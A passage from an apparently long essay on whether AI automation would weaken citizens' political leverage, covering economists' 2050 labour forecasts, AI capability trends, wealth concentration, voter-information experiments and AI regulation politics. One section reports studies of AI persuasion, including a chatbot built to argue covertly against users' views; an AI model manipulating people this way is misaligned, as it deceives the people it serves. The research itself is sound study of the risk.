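The economists then forecast the American economy in 2050, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are their median answers:

| | Starting figure (2023 or 2025) | 2050 overall | 2050 after rapid progress |
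|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the last column, most people who work today would still have jobs. The economists expect 6 percent unemployment in that case, so about 52 percent of adults would be working, compared with 59 percent in November 2026, a loss of roughly one job in eight. Karger and colleagues attribute only about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI, because labor force participation falls to 59.2 percent even in the slow scenario as the population ages.

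The economists are very unsure of these figures. The typical economist's 80 percent range for labor force participation after rapid AI progress runs from 45.5 to 61 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. This range understates how much economists disagree with each other. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the answers, they found about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 percent. That would be more than a quarter below today's level, with tens of millions fewer people in the workforce.

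### Much faster forecasts

AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In software, AI has passed the one-day jobs of the slow scenario and is approaching the five-day jobs of the moderate one, four years early. The comparison is rough, since doing "almost all" such jobs is harder than doing half of them, and robots are further behind. But the 39 percent that economists gave to slow progress now looks much too high.

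AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

That estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 percent under even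 their most aggressive model. Since their forecasts changed so much in that time, they may change again.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI systems could improve themselves enormously using a fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is a cautious forecast among people who work on AI, but it implies far more automation by 2050 than the median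 economist expects. Full automation in 2040 would come only just in time to affect a study of policy proposals from 2037 to 2046.

Expecting faster AI would not by itself bring the economists' forecasts much closer to Erdil's. If someone accepted their forecasts for each scenario but raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 60 percent, expected participation in 2050 would fall only from 58.3 to about 56.5 percent, treating the medians as averages. The dispute is mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a statistical breakdown of the economists' disagreements. However, the rapid scenario has no upper limit, and some economists may have pictured AI much weaker than Lifland and colleagues expect.

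### Why employers lag behind

An AI model with a time horizon of one day can't necessarily replace someone for a week. If it completes each day-long task half the time, it will complete five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Somebody has to check its work and restart it, so the employer saves labour but still needs staff.

AI is also best at tasks with checkable answers, and many jobs include few such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a model like GPT-6 can't automate all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic learning abilities.

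Better models may overcome those limits, but the economists in the survey gave other reasons for delay that would remain. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, partly because businesses had to reorganise around them. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and laws or customers may insist on a human. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect it to assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They forecast very wide use of AI, mostly by people who still have jobs.

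The comparison with electricity is weak because AI that outperforms human experts could plan a company's reorganisation and write the software for it, while electric motors could not redesign the factories they went into. New firms with hardly any staff could also undercut those that were slow to change. If the rapid scenario arrived in 2030, employers would have twenty years to adapt before 2050. Yet the economists expect white-collar work to remain at about 20 percent of the labour force even if AI surpasses every paralegal and clerk. That is hard to believe unless employers keep people on for reasons other than their skill.

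### Jobs and wages so far

American employment figures show no sign of mass replacement of workers. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Labor force participation was 61.8 percent and had barely moved since January. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, almost no change for an economy of that size.

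The labour force shrank by about a million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number with jobs hardly changed. If AI were driving people out of work and they had given up looking, more people outside the labour force would probably say they wanted a job. The number who said so fell by over half a million in November. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that most people who want work already have it.

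Pay is less encouraging, since hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Falling real wages when unemployment is so low could mean that workers have lost bargaining power, though a burst of inflation could also explain the fall.

AI may reduce employment among young workers first. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

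Workers' share of output has been falling for much longer. In a survey of research on automation, the economist Pascual Restrepo describes a notable decline in the United States over the past 40 years, especially in manufacturing and retail, and finds wide support for the idea that automation displaces workers. The decline qualifies Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the wage share has stayed around 60 percent for a century. It also shows that automation can shift income towards owners for decades without causing mass unemployment.

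We can't tell from these figures what will happen by 2050, because employers have had today's models for only months. Given how fast AI is improving, it seems about 75 percent likely that it will be able to do nearly all work by 2040. If it can, the chance that employers and governments would let it replace most workers within ten years is close to 50 percent. Together these judgements imply a little under a 40 percent chance that machines will do most of today's paid work by 2050. That is far higher than the economists' answers imply and lower than many AI forecasters would say.

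### How much automation is enough?

Job losses are a poor measure of how much leverage workers lose, because elites depend on some jobs much more than others. Suppose 5 percent of a country's workers run its ports, lorries, power grid and phone networks. Suppose also that a strike by them would stop 60 percent of output, because other people can't work without fuel, parts or electricity.

This group could still cripple the economy by striking even if machines replaced half of all workers, as long as its own members kept their jobs. If machines replaced only this group, unemployment would rise by at most five percentage points and most people would notice little change at work, but the country's most effective strike would no longer be possible. To do similar damage, a large part of the remaining workforce would have to strike together, which is much harder to organise.

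Some workers could therefore lose leverage before labour-force participation falls much. In the moderate scenario, vehicles can drive themselves anywhere a person can, so lorry drivers could lose their power to stop deliveries.

Workers who keep the key jobs are more likely to bargain for other people too if they belong to unions that cover many trades, but automation seems to weaken unions. Agnolin, in a thesis on the politics of economic change, found that union membership fell in the regions of Western Europe most exposed to automation, mainly because employment moved away from unionised industries. Workers can also lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. In Leduc and Liu's model (*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, 2023), the threat of automation holds down wages even if the employer never installs a machine. Their model concerns pay, but a government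 facing a strike could make the same threat.

For tax revenue, though, total income matters more than who earns it. The economists' forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Workers would receive about $24.6 trillion (45 percent) after rapid progress and $21.9 trillion (50 percent) in the overall forecast, so rapid progress would leave the government with more wages to tax. The government would stop needing its people as taxpayers only if automation went well beyond what the median economist expects even with rapid progress.

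Most of the economists expected military jobs to increase between 2025 and 2030, and their answers did not clearly differ when they assumed rapid AI progress. This is mild evidence that citizens will not lose their leverage as soldiers early on, but we can infer little from it about the 2040s.

### Who would own the machines?

Citizens who lose wages to automation could keep their political influence if they own the machines. Imagine two countries with identical employment figures, each of which has automated half its jobs. In one, pension funds and a public investment fund give the median household a good share of the profits. Its people can afford to fund parties, newspapers and lawsuits, and a government that wants investment has to consider millions of small owners. In the other, a few hundred families own nearly everything, and everyone else depends on a government that needs those families'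 money.

The economists forecast that, with rapid progress, the richest tenth of American households would hold 80 percent of the wealth. The average household in that group would then own 36 times as much as the average household in the other nine tenths, up from 22 times in 2023. The superforecasters expect the top tenth to hold 75 percent.

The richest tenth of Americans last held 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1939. Four years earlier, Congress had created Social Security and given most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, so a government can respond to ordinary people even when wealth is that unequal. But factory owners in 1939 needed millions of workers, and the United States has never had wealth that concentrated in an economy that needed few workers.

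The top tenth is also too broad a group to show the concentration that most worries pessimists, since it includes many doctors and small-business owners. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies may build that computing power and rent it to them, so the profits could spread more widely than control of the technology. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, which lets ordinary savers and pension funds share in its profits, but a small stake held through a pension fund gives a saver little say in how the company uses its power.

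### Would voters choose less automation?

Ownership also affects how much automation people want. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model automation as a political choice. In their model, automation raises output up to a point but lowers workers' share of it, so the amount a household wants depends on how much of its income comes from wages rather than capital, such as shares and property.

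In an invented example, automation raises the average household's income from $100,000 to $110,000. Average wages fall from $60,000 to $55,000, while average income from capital rises from $40,000 to $55,000. The median household earns 90 percent of the average wage but owns a fifth of the average capital.

| Median household's income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $54,000 | $49,500 |
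| Capital | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Total | $62,000 | $60,500 |
| Total if every household owned the same amount of capital | $94,000 | $104,500 |

The median household would vote against this automation even though it makes the country richer, but would vote for it if ownership were equal. Jacobs and Zamparelli conclude that when wealth is more concentrated than wages, a democracy with one vote per person chooses less automation than the market would. If votes were proportional to wealth, the country might choose too much. In the example, wealthy owners would gain from still more automation that cut average income to $108,000 but raised capital's share to 55 percent, because income from capital would rise to $59,400. The more concentrated wealth is, the more the two voting systems' choices differ. Using American data, Jacobs and Zamparelli find that the choice of system could greatly change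 workers' share of income.

If this is right, democracy may slow the process that pessimists fear. Voters can't set the level of automation directly, but they can support taxes on it, licensing rules or a legal requirement for human staff. But the model assumes that policy follows the median voter, which is in dispute. If policy follows the affluent instead, the result would be closer to that of the system in which votes depend on wealth. Competition between countries could also make voters reluctant to hold back their own industries.

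Voters might prefer to accept automation and take a share of the profits. Kreamer's *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that if workers decided by majority vote, they would eventually tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of the American public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists, and 48 percent supported a basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 37 percent of economists.

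Even a government that served only the owners might limit automation. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models companies that automate without considering that greater inequality makes a successful revolt more likely. In the model, a state acting for all the owners therefore limits automation, but it can allow more if it shares some of the gains with workers or represses them. Automating the police could remove one of the owners' reasons for keeping people in work.

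## Could cheap information and engaged publics make politicians more responsive?

Voters who want to limit automation, or to share its profits, first have to find out what their representatives are doing about it. This currently takes more effort than most people are willing to make. To learn how her state legislator voted on sick pay, for example, a voter has to find the bill, work out which of several votes mattered and look up the roll call.

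Optimists think AI will make politicians more responsive in three ways. Citizens will learn what politicians do, because an AI system can read every bill and vote and explain them to anyone who asks. Politicians will learn what citizens want, because AI can interview thousands of constituents for less than a traditional poll costs. Finally, citizens will find it easier to act, whether by writing to officials, organising their neighbours or voting on ballot questions. Each change helps the others, since a politician who knows that voters are watching has more reason to find out what they want.

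None of this requires citizens to have jobs. A retired or unemployed person with a vote and a good AI system could hold a politician to account as well as a dock worker could. So if the optimists are right, better information could make up for some of the leverage citizens lose to automation.

### Do informed voters get more from politicians?

Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from India. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, followed 16 states from 1958 to 1992 to see how much food and disaster relief state governments provided when harvests failed or floods ruined crops. In simplified form, they estimated:

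Relief = state and year effects + a × Shock + b × Newspapers + c × (Shock × Newspapers) + e

The coefficient c shows that a government reacts more strongly to the same shock when more people read newspapers. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more.

The result probably doesn't just reflect better government in states where newspapers are more common. State income had no detectable effect on relief, and the result came entirely from papers in regional languages, which cover local disasters and which poorer people can read. A general advantage in education or wealth would probably have produced a similar result for English and Hindi papers, but their circulation made no difference.

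James Snyder and David Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, found something similar in the United States. Some congressional districts happen to closely match the area where a newspaper sells most of its copies, so the paper covers that district's representative. Other districts are divided among papers whose readers mostly live elsewhere. Where the match is poor, papers print less about the representative and residents know less. Those representatives also appear less often as witnesses before committees, vote with their party more often, and bring home less federal money.

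AI can summarise local news only if someone reports it first. Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School estimate that the United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005. AI could transcribe a council meeting but would be less likely to find out why the mayor's brother-in-law won the paving contract. If people get their news from AI summaries and stop paying for newspapers, they might know less about local politicians than they do now.

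Brazil provides a more direct test of what voters do with new information. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money, and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 373 first-term mayors according to whether the audit came before or after the 2004 election. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chances. What mattered was what the auditors found:

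| What the auditors found | Effect of publishing before the election on the chance of re-election |
|---|---|
| Two violations | 7 points lower |
| Three violations | Almost 14 points lower |
| Two violations, in a place with one local radio station | 11 points lower |
| No violations, in a place with local radio | 17 points higher |

Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt, and changed their minds only when the audit results were much better or worse than they expected.

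These results made voter information campaigns look promising, and researchers then tried to repeat them on a larger scale. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. In the two months before an election, voters received leaflets, text messages or videos about how their politicians had performed. The researchers separated good news, generally meaning news better than the voter had expected, from bad news.

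Across six completed trials and 24,007 observations, neither good nor bad news about incumbents had a detectable effect on support for them. Good news raised support by 0.62 percentage points. Bad news, which was expected to lower support, raised it by 0.36 points. Both estimates are well within the margin of error. The trials could reliably detect only effects that changed about 5 or more of every 100 votes, so smaller effects are possible. The information also didn't change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort.

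Leaflets mostly didn't matter, but audits in Brazil did, most likely because the audits were public. Radio presenters discussed them, and rival candidates used them in their campaigns, including one who showed the findings on a large screen in the centre of town. A voter who hears about a scandal on the radio knows that her neighbours have heard about it too, whereas someone who reads a leaflet at home may doubt that anyone else cares. In three of the places that Dunning and colleagues studied, researchers also gave voters the information in public meetings. Good news then had a large effect, though mostly because of one study, and bad news still had no effect.

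Asking an AI system about a politician is more like reading a leaflet than listening to the radio, which is a problem for optimists. The exchange is private, and two neighbours may get different answers. But the person has chosen to ask, can ask follow-up questions, and may trust the source more than a stranger's text message. AI could also help journalists and opposition candidates make information public, which seems more promising than millions of private conversations.

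### Do politicians want to know what voters think?

The second step assumes that politicians sometimes go against voters because they don't know what voters want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this in New Mexico, where the governor had called a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider his spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

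*Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) points out that legislators talk to each other. If some of them shared the survey results with colleagues in the half that didn't receive them, a simple comparison of the two halves could understate the effect.

This is the most encouraging experiment for the optimists because the legislators faced no new threat. Nobody told constituents how their legislators voted, and nobody campaigned against those who ignored the survey. The legislators apparently wanted to follow public opinion, or feared that they might someday have to answer for ignoring it, and lacked only information about what their constituents thought.

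A later study suggests that such legislators are hard to reach. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Earlier surveys had shown that legislators and their staff often misjudge those opinions, but despite repeated invitations, only 11 percent opened the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who did were no better at describing what their constituents thought.

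The two results are compatible. The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about a vote they were about to cast, whereas the dashboard required its users to look up general information. AI could make the New Mexico approach routine by putting a short estimate of district opinion next to every bill. But many politicians already have access to polls, and Kalla and Porter's results suggest that a shortage of data isn't the main problem for most of them.

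AI is also making letters from constituents, a traditional source of information for politicians, less reliable. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 35,000 letters on six issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the machine-written letters almost as often as the human-written ones, and on three of the issues the response rates did not detectably differ. Today's models write much better letters than GPT-3 did.

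Fake opinion was a problem even before such models. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and a college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

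A legislator who can't tell which letters are real may reasonably stop reading them and rely on people she knows, such as donors, lobbyists and local business owners. This would hurt the median citizen more than the affluent, who are more likely to know her personally. Random-sample surveys would avoid the problem if the respondents are real people who answer for themselves. Checking whether writers live in the district would also help, but it would make it harder to write anonymously.

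### Proxies and deliberation

AI would help most with the third step if it did some of the political work itself. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whose book AI Frontiers excerpted, imagine an AI proxy that infers a citizen's position on a ballot question from her past votes and conversations. It would consult her only when unsure, and she could decide how often. Ballot questions would no longer need yes-or-no answers, since proxies could compare many versions of a proposal. Governments could also consult the proxies continuously. In the most radical version, a legislature of millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws.

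The strongest argument for AI proxies is equality. Poorer people vote less, partly because voting and reading about politics take time, and that gap might shrink if everybody had an equally good proxy. The two authors also warn that a proxy might misjudge its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that people form their political views by arguing with each other, so citizens who left the arguing to machines might eventually have few convictions for a proxy to represent.

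A more basic difficulty is that politicians can overrule voters. In November 2024 about 58 percent of Missouri's voters approved a law that raised the minimum wage and guaranteed paid sick leave. The next year the legislature repealed the sick leave guarantee. Voting on a hundred questions instead of five wouldn't have prevented that. Voters could punish the legislators at the next election, but many held safe seats.

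AI-assisted deliberation is more developed than proxies. Its best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

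Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. These were good results for 2024, though the preference was slight. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reviews earlier experiments that also found that AI could improve political conversation. In one, a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of its suggestions and respected their opponents more afterwards.

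Recent work has concentrated on designing such tools. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook whose contributors propose assistants that check facts, track unresolved disagreements, or help people without much education turn their experiences into arguments. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tools help democracy only if the discussion is open to everyone and connected to a decision-making institution, but presents this as an untested framework.

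The weak part of public consultations is usually their connection to decisions. Rymon describes the national consultation that the French government held in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests. Its website limited people to four themes, didn't let them debate, and didn't show which proposals were popular. The protesters used the same company's software for their own consultation, which had eight themes, open debate and a popularity ranking. Better technology would not have helped the government's version, because the government had chosen what people could say. The Swiss city of Aarau is one exception. It let residents vote on how to spend 50,000 francs and used a counting method that gave more of them a project they liked. Governments seem more willing to hand over decisions of that size than decisions about how to tax AI.

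### Who persuades whom?

Making policy follow public opinion more closely, as the optimists want, would help citizens less if someone else could easily change their opinions. A study of opinion and policy might find that politicians were highly responsive, even though whoever ran the most persuasive AI was shaping public opinion and, through it, policy.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A 2024 review by Summerfield and colleagues is now out of date. It found that AI-written messages shifted opinion by only a few percentage points and were about as persuasive as messages written by people, and that tailoring them to the individual made no clear difference.

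In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points.

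An AI company probably couldn't change the public's mind on AI taxes just by slanting its chatbot's everyday answers, although even a 1-point shift would matter in a close election. The large effect came from conversations about politics, and outside an experiment most people would have to be willing to have them. They would also hear from the other side. Cheap persuasion could also help ordinary citizens. A tenants' group that can't afford canvassers, for example, could use AI to raise money and recruit members. The danger is greatest when one side can pay for far more conversations than the other, or can decide which arguments the most popular AI systems will make.

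### Is a backlash a form of responsiveness?

People who lose out from automation have already changed how they vote. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used characteristics such as age and education to predict which job each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots spread. They didn't use people's current jobs because a former car worker who now delivers parcels would appear to be safe from robots. They then combined how easily robots could do the predicted job with how fast the person's country was installing robots.

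People who were more exposed by this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural conservatism and exposure to globalisation.

The result gives the optimists some support. Workers whom robots could replace had less bargaining power with employers, but they could still vote, and politicians competed for their votes. However, a change in how these workers voted does not show that policy changed.

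Policy has also changed in some areas. Many European governments have tightened immigration rules, which most radical-right voters want. By the definition used here, that counts as responsiveness, even if immigration had nothing to do with why the voters lost their jobs. But it doesn't necessarily make them better off. David Autor, Anne Beck and colleagues found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that other countries' retaliation reduced employment. People in the protected areas still became more likely to vote for Donald Trump. Politicians can therefore win support from people harmed by economic change without reducing the harm, so they have less reason to look for policies that would.

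A backlash can also lower responsiveness later. If angry voters elect a leader who weakens courts and election authorities, they may get the policies they want for a few years and then lose the ability to remove him.

### AI policy as a live test

AI regulation is a useful test because the public has fairly clear views on it and rich companies are spending heavily to influence it. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while only 9 percent preferred faster development. Most members of the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues also supported a government job guarantee.

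Politicians have acted on some of this:

| Date | Decision | Closer to what most people say they want? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models | No |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against blocking most state regulation of AI | Yes |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes |
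| December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | No |
| December 2025 | New York passes a similar law to California's, after cutting the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million | Partly |
| July 2026 | Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Yes |

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the Illinois law is the first state law of its kind. Congress has passed neither a comparable federal law nor a job guarantee, but this is weak evidence that Congress ignores the public, since Gilens and Page found that even proposals with 80 percent support usually fail.

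AI companies and investors have become major political donors. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's AI law. A campaign against one politician can discourage others from supporting AI bills.

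On this evidence, politicians have partly followed public opinion, mostly in states led by Democrats, and have weakened laws where companies objected. But it is hard to tell whether politicians were following the public or the members of the elite who agreed with it. The industry is divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. State officials opposed the Senate proposal partly to keep their own powers. People can also easily support safety rules in a survey, but few choose their candidate because of them.

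A proposal that nearly all AI companies opposed and most voters wanted would be a better test. A large tax on AI profits might be one, if it ever came to a vote.

Local disputes over data centres come closer to such a test, because the companies want to build and many residents object. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents had learned about the plans, gone to meetings and threatened to vote councillors out, much as the optimists' three steps describe. It also helped that the companies needed planning permission and that a few hundred angry voters can decide a council election, advantages that people lack on most national questions.

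### When citizens can't punish anyone

Besley and Burgess's model of Indian politics shows why those advantages matter. Some politicians in the model always help people in need and some never do. The rest help only if it improves their chance of re-election. Vulnerable citizens who learn that the incumbent has helped will vote for him, and those who learn nothing stay at home. Everyone else votes for other reasons. Extra help then raises the incumbent's chance of winning by:

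γσΔs / [(1 − γ)w]

Here γ is the vulnerable share of the population, σ is turnout among vulnerable people, Δs is the increase in the share of them who know about the help, and w is the width of the range within which the incumbent's support among everyone else might fall.

Suppose that 40 percent of people are vulnerable, 60 percent of them vote if they are informed, and support among everyone else could fall anywhere within a 20-point range. If another quarter of the vulnerable learn of extra help from the incumbent, the incumbent's chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points. If AI doubled the number who found out, this gain would double, unless victory became certain first.

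But this formula multiplies information by turnout, so if vulnerable people can't vote, informing all of them achieves nothing. The formula also applies only while the result is in doubt, because an incumbent who is sure to win or sure to lose makes no effort, however well informed voters are. The Indian data fit this, since governments reacted more strongly to crop failures and floods where turnout had been higher and where the main parties were more evenly matched. However, Dunning and colleagues found no sign that information mattered more in competitive elections, though they measured how voters reacted, not what politicians did.

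Information could still help people without a vote that counts if a politician wants to do right by them but doesn't know how. Some of the New Mexico legislators may have been in that position. Information could also help if someone other than voters can punish politicians. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that previously audited Brazilian municipalities later had 8 percent less corruption. Its estimates suggest that mayors mostly feared prosecution and other consequences outside elections.

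Authoritarian countries show what happens when ordinary citizens can't remove their rulers. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third responded to a plain request. Considerably more responded when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal party member made no difference. Some officials acted once they knew what a citizen needed, but others did so only when ignoring the request might get them into trouble.

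In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran tested transparency by itself in Vietnam, where the Communist Party decides who may stand for the National Assembly. They randomly chose delegates and had a popular online newspaper publish profiles of their work in parliament. Overall, the profiled delegates performed no better. Where more people used the internet and could read the profiles, these delegates took less part in debates and were less likely to be re-elected. Publicity seems to have made them worry more about offending the party, which could end their careers, than about pleasing constituents, who had little power to save them.

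## Would elections, courts and protest still constrain elites if labour lost its value?

Retired Americans produce very little, yet Joe Biden and Donald Trump both promised not to cut their Social Security pensions. If political power came only from being useful to the economy, politicians could safely ignore pensioners. Perhaps citizens could lose their jobs to machines and still keep most of their influence.

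Pessimists reply that pensioners live among people who work, and that elections constrain rulers only while someone enforces the results. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but the second is harder to answer.

### Pensioners

About three quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. Retirement may also make people more effective in politics. Some economists argue that workers split their political effort between the concerns of their age group and those of their occupation, while retired people can devote all of theirs to pensions. If so, people who lost their jobs to machines might become a large and single-minded bloc.

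The economist Robin Hanson argues by analogy with retirees that law could protect people even from far more capable robots. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he sees no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate everyone over 100. Threatened groups would retaliate, and exterminating them would disrupt their many ties to others. *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among such robots to choosing a country to retire in, where one mostly wants neighbours who respect property rights. But Hanson is writing about whether people would survive, which falls far short of keeping political influence, and property rights offer little protection to people with few assets.

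Pensioners also have working children, who would otherwise have to support them, and younger voters expect to be old one day. In an automated economy, few voters would have relatives whose work was needed. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that law protects the weak only while a majority, measured by power rather than number of people, stays committed to it. That commitment may depend on human traits such as empathy, which robots might lack, though this is less of a worry if humans still hold power.

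A French example suggests that votes can succeed where workers' economic leverage fails. In 2023 the government raised the pension age from 62 to 64, despite marches of over a million people and strikes by railway and refinery workers, who had plenty of leverage. Late in 2025 parliament suspended the change, because an election had left nobody with a majority and the minority government needed the Socialists' votes to survive.

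### Competing for votes

Boix expects elections to do much to protect democracy. When an economic shock hurts the deciding voter, politicians who fear losing office respond, perhaps by paying for retraining or blocking a technology. This eases tensions that might otherwise threaten democracy, a process he calls "re-equilibration". It can work even if most voters are unemployed, since a party can win by promising them a share of the profits.

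But it works only if politicians stay accountable to the public, and Boix worries that AI's owners will use their money to prevent this. Until the early 1990s, the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of all contributions to federal campaigns. By 2012 they gave 40 percent, about four times as much as trade unions, which had once roughly matched them. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, a later summary of his book, Boix finds little support for the idea that AI will automatically endanger democracy, but he foresees a possible decline in how far elections hold policymakers to account, which is close to what the pessimists predict.

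David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that politicians could deliver what voters want even if they tried. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that candidates will promise to protect jobs from AI but find no workable way to slow automation. He expects voters to keep switching parties and being disappointed, because any party that wins will face the same competition from other countries. His argument is more convincing about jobs than about money. Even if competition forces a government to let its companies use AI, the government may still be able to tax them and share the proceeds.

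### Would owning the machines protect people?

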